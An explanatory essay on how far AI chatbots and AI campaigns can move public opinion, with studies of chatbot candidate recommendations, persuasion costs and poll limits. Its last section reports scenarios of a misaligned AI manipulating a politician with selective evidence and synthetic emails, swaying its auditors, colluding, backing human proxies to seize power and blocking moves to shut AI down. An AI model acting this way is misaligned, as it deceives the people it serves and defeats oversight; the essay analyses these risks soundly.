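Chatbots recommend candidates more often in longer conversations. NPR's reporters posed as three kinds of New York voter and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five refused at first, but four gave lists of candidates after two or three prompts, once the reporters said they were in a hurry. In a Yale study, reported in Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية*, about 2,500 people who used chatbots at least weekly talked to them freely before the midterms. About 36% asked for help choosing a Senate candidate. When users asked for a recommendation after sharing their political views,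 ChatGPT gave one in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%.

The Yale and Princeton results probably differ so much because the Princeton questions mentioned a single priority, such as the cost of living, while the Yale participants could explain themselves over several messages. The 36% can't be applied to the electorate, since everyone in the study was already a regular user. A chatbot that matches people to candidates by their stated views can change votes, but it may change few of those views.

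Campaigns are trying to use AI more deliberately. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns that experimented with AI text messages to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. NPR reports that campaigns and influence operations also write web pages designed for chatbots to pick up and repeat. These pages could be a cheaper way to reach a large audience, because chatbot users have already chosen to ask a question.

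### What a persuaded voter costs

A campaign that wants its own AI to talk to voters has to get them to start the conversation. Chen and colleagues tried three ways of doing this. They spent $199.74 on advertisements on Meta's social networks inviting people to chat, and got 55 conversations. Computing cost about $0.05 per conversation, so each one cost $3.68. If a conversation leaves support five points higher after five weeks, one lasting convert takes 20 conversations:

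$3.68 × 20 = about $74

Offering people $1 to take part cut the cost to $53 per convert, and recruiting through Prolific, a website where people do paid surveys, cut it to $48. The researchers estimated that a conventional campaign advertisement on YouTube costs $100 per convert.

This comparison depends heavily on an assumption about how much of an experimental effect survives in the real world. People in a survey experiment have to watch an advertisement, but on YouTube they may ignore it, so the researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals to estimate how much of the effect would remain. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%, because field trials often find minimal effects and experts tend to overrate persuasion. They assumed that chatbots would keep 100% of their effect.

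At 14%, an advertisement would shift support by 0.7 points and cost $0.05 per viewing, or about $7 per convert, which would make advertising roughly seven to ten times cheaper than the chatbot. Some discount to the advertisements' effect makes sense, since someone who types replies to a chatbot is at least attentive. But the people who answered the Meta advertisements engaged less than the paid participants, so the chatbot's effect needs a discount too. The study therefore doesn't show which method is cheaper.

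Of 8,253 people who saw an advertisement offering $1, 73 (less than 1%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million such conversations and 57,000 votes. That would shift the adult population by 0.02 percentage points, less than a tenth of what the median attitude moves in a year. Recruiting through Prolific is cheaper, but it has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for 5,500 votes.

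If the cost per person persuaded stayed the same at any scale, which is unlikely, moving national opinion by one point for five weeks would require persuading 2.65 million people and cost $130 million to $200 million. Focus on the Family took in about that much each year while public opinion was moving against its position on gay rights.

### Has AI moved a national poll?

No one has yet reliably traced a movement in a national poll to AI, in the American midterms of November 2026 or elsewhere. Reports on those elections describe AI giving wrong deadlines, inventing claims and recommending candidates when pressed. These errors and recommendations could affect individual voters, but the reports don't show that a party's national support changed.

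The lack of evidence for an effect is only weak evidence against one, because polls couldn't detect an effect of the likely size. Detecting a shift of 0.15 points would take two polls of about 850,000 people each. Dimock (2026) writes in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* that fake respondents and surveys answered by AI had made polling harder that year. An effect of half a point could have decided a close Senate race without anyone being able to prove it.

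A comparison between towns, like the one for Fox News, wouldn't work either, because chatbots became available almost everywhere at once. A better approach would be to pay randomly chosen voters to take their political questions to a chatbot for several months, then compare their opinions with those of other voters. Kalla and Broockman did much the same when they paid Fox viewers to watch CNN.

### Is the slow record a fair baseline?

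The record can be read to mean that AI would take years or decades to change mass opinion. Chen and colleagues come close to this view, concluding that chatbots don't currently threaten democracies much more than human campaigns do, though they expect the risk to grow as models improve and more people use them. Kiley and Vaisey's panel results also support this reading, since most adults who change an answer later go back to their earlier one.

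The GSS data from 1972 to 2016 support this side of the argument. Over that period Americans got cable television, the web, smartphones and social media, each of which gave persuaders new ways to reach people. The median attitude still moved by only a quarter of a point a year. To break the pattern, a new medium would have to differ from all of these, and one side of a contested issue would have to use it better than the other.

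Hackenburg and colleagues argue that AI might differ because operations that spread disinformation or try to influence individuals have always been limited by a shortage of human workers, and AI removes that limit. They also warn that contests now decided by human skill and motivation could depend on who has the most capable system. If opinion changed slowly in the past because good persuaders were scarce and faced opponents of similar strength, past rates are little guide to how fast it would change when one side has millions of tireless AI persuaders.

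Reaching the 13% of American adults needed to match the median attitude would take about 34 million conversations a year. In Miami, 56 canvassers managed about 500, so no human campaign could hold that many. An AI could, for about $1.7 million in computing. But at the prices Chen and colleagues paid, finding people willing to talk would cost another $80 million to $125 million. Willing listeners would therefore still be scarce, even with AI doing the persuading. In their earlier trials, Hackenburg and colleagues called people's willingness to sustain demanding political conversations a critical bottleneck outside surveys.

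That bottleneck could shrink, because a campaign has to pay strangers to talk, but a company that runs a popular assistant already has their attention. If people come to use one assistant for work, news and advice, it could try to influence their politics without anyone recruiting them for a separate conversation. Suppose half of all adults used assistants that suddenly began arguing for the same policy, with the 12.9-point immediate effect of the newer models. National opinion would move by about 6.5 points within weeks, then fall back over the following months, leaving a gain of about one point. If the assistants argued for a presidential candidate instead, with an effect of 2.5 points, the immediate shift would be about 1.25 points.

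These temporary shifts matter because a referendum or an election takes place on one day. An effect that fades in a month is almost useless for changing a culture, but the fading matters little to a campaign that times its messages well. For that case, the effects of other late messages are a better baseline than a rate averaged over decades. Near the end of a general election, those effects are close to zero when people already know the candidates.

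#### What crises prove

Crises are the strongest evidence that public opinion can change faster than it usually does. Finnish support for joining NATO rose by 25 points in about six weeks, and presidential approval has jumped by more than 30 points in days.

But these shifts followed events that nearly everyone heard about and few leaders disputed. An AI campaign can't carry out an invasion, but it might invent an event. In late October 2026, several AI tools repeated a fabricated accusation against James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas. AFP found that the tools cited the fact-checkers once the claim had been widely debunked. A false crisis would probably be hard to sustain where journalists can contradict it.

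It would last longer where they can't. A government that controlled its citizens' assistants as well as its television could remove most of the opposing persuasion. The benchmark rates come from polls in the United States, which has competing parties and a free press, so they are a poor guide to what such a government could do.

### Persuading a few people instead of a majority

A different worry is that a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, could use persuasion to gain power. Hackenburg and colleagues mention a modest version, in which the AI sways its auditors. National rates of opinion change have little bearing on this risk, because persuading a few well-placed people might be enough.

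The essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026) gives the example of an AI that tries to get a politician to stop trusting a longtime adviser. Over a month, the politician sees a think-tank report, written with AI help, which finds that the adviser's past recommendations were bad. The politician also gets emails from constituents, some of them synthetic, demanding what the adviser opposed. When the politician asks for the case in the adviser's defence, the AI supplies the weakest arguments.

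The politician in the essay trusts his AI because its advice has been right many times, and because he once ignored it and suffered for it. He has no reason to single out one surprising claim for checking, and if he checks everything, rivals who trust their own AIs will move faster than he does. The essay rejects the usual picture of a salesman pressing a doubtful claim.

The essay then answers three objections. The first is that governments will adopt AI too slowly, to which it replies that the Pentagon announced in January 2026 that it would put Grok on its networks. The second is that people are stubborn, to which it replies that a good adviser's record, colleagues' beliefs and the selection of evidence all move people in the same direction. The third is that the truth will come out. The essay concedes that a competing AI might expose the lie, but only if it wanted to and could.

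The account is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes that nobody has taken precautions, that training can't easily correct the AI, and that different AIs may collude. Its claim covers only beliefs slightly outside the normal range. No trial has tested anything similar on officials who have their own staff and sources.

Society might also push back. In *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a friend of the writer argues that there is "mostly an efficient market for power", in which others quickly contest anyone's unusual gains and people, unlike software, adapt to new tricks. The writer replies that some individuals have still taken over nations, so an AI could do the same by backing several human proxies, though the writer expects it to have quicker routes.

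History supports part of that reply. Hitler became chancellor even though his party had never won a majority in a national election. But most people who try to seize a country fail, and those failures seldom become famous. An AI with several proxies could survive some failures, although each failure would risk alerting its opponents.

Public opinion could still matter, because voters can press governments to restrict or shut down AI systems. An AI, or a company that wanted to avoid regulation, would only need to stop a majority from forming in support of such measures, or to keep the issue from affecting elections. Slow change in opinion would help it.
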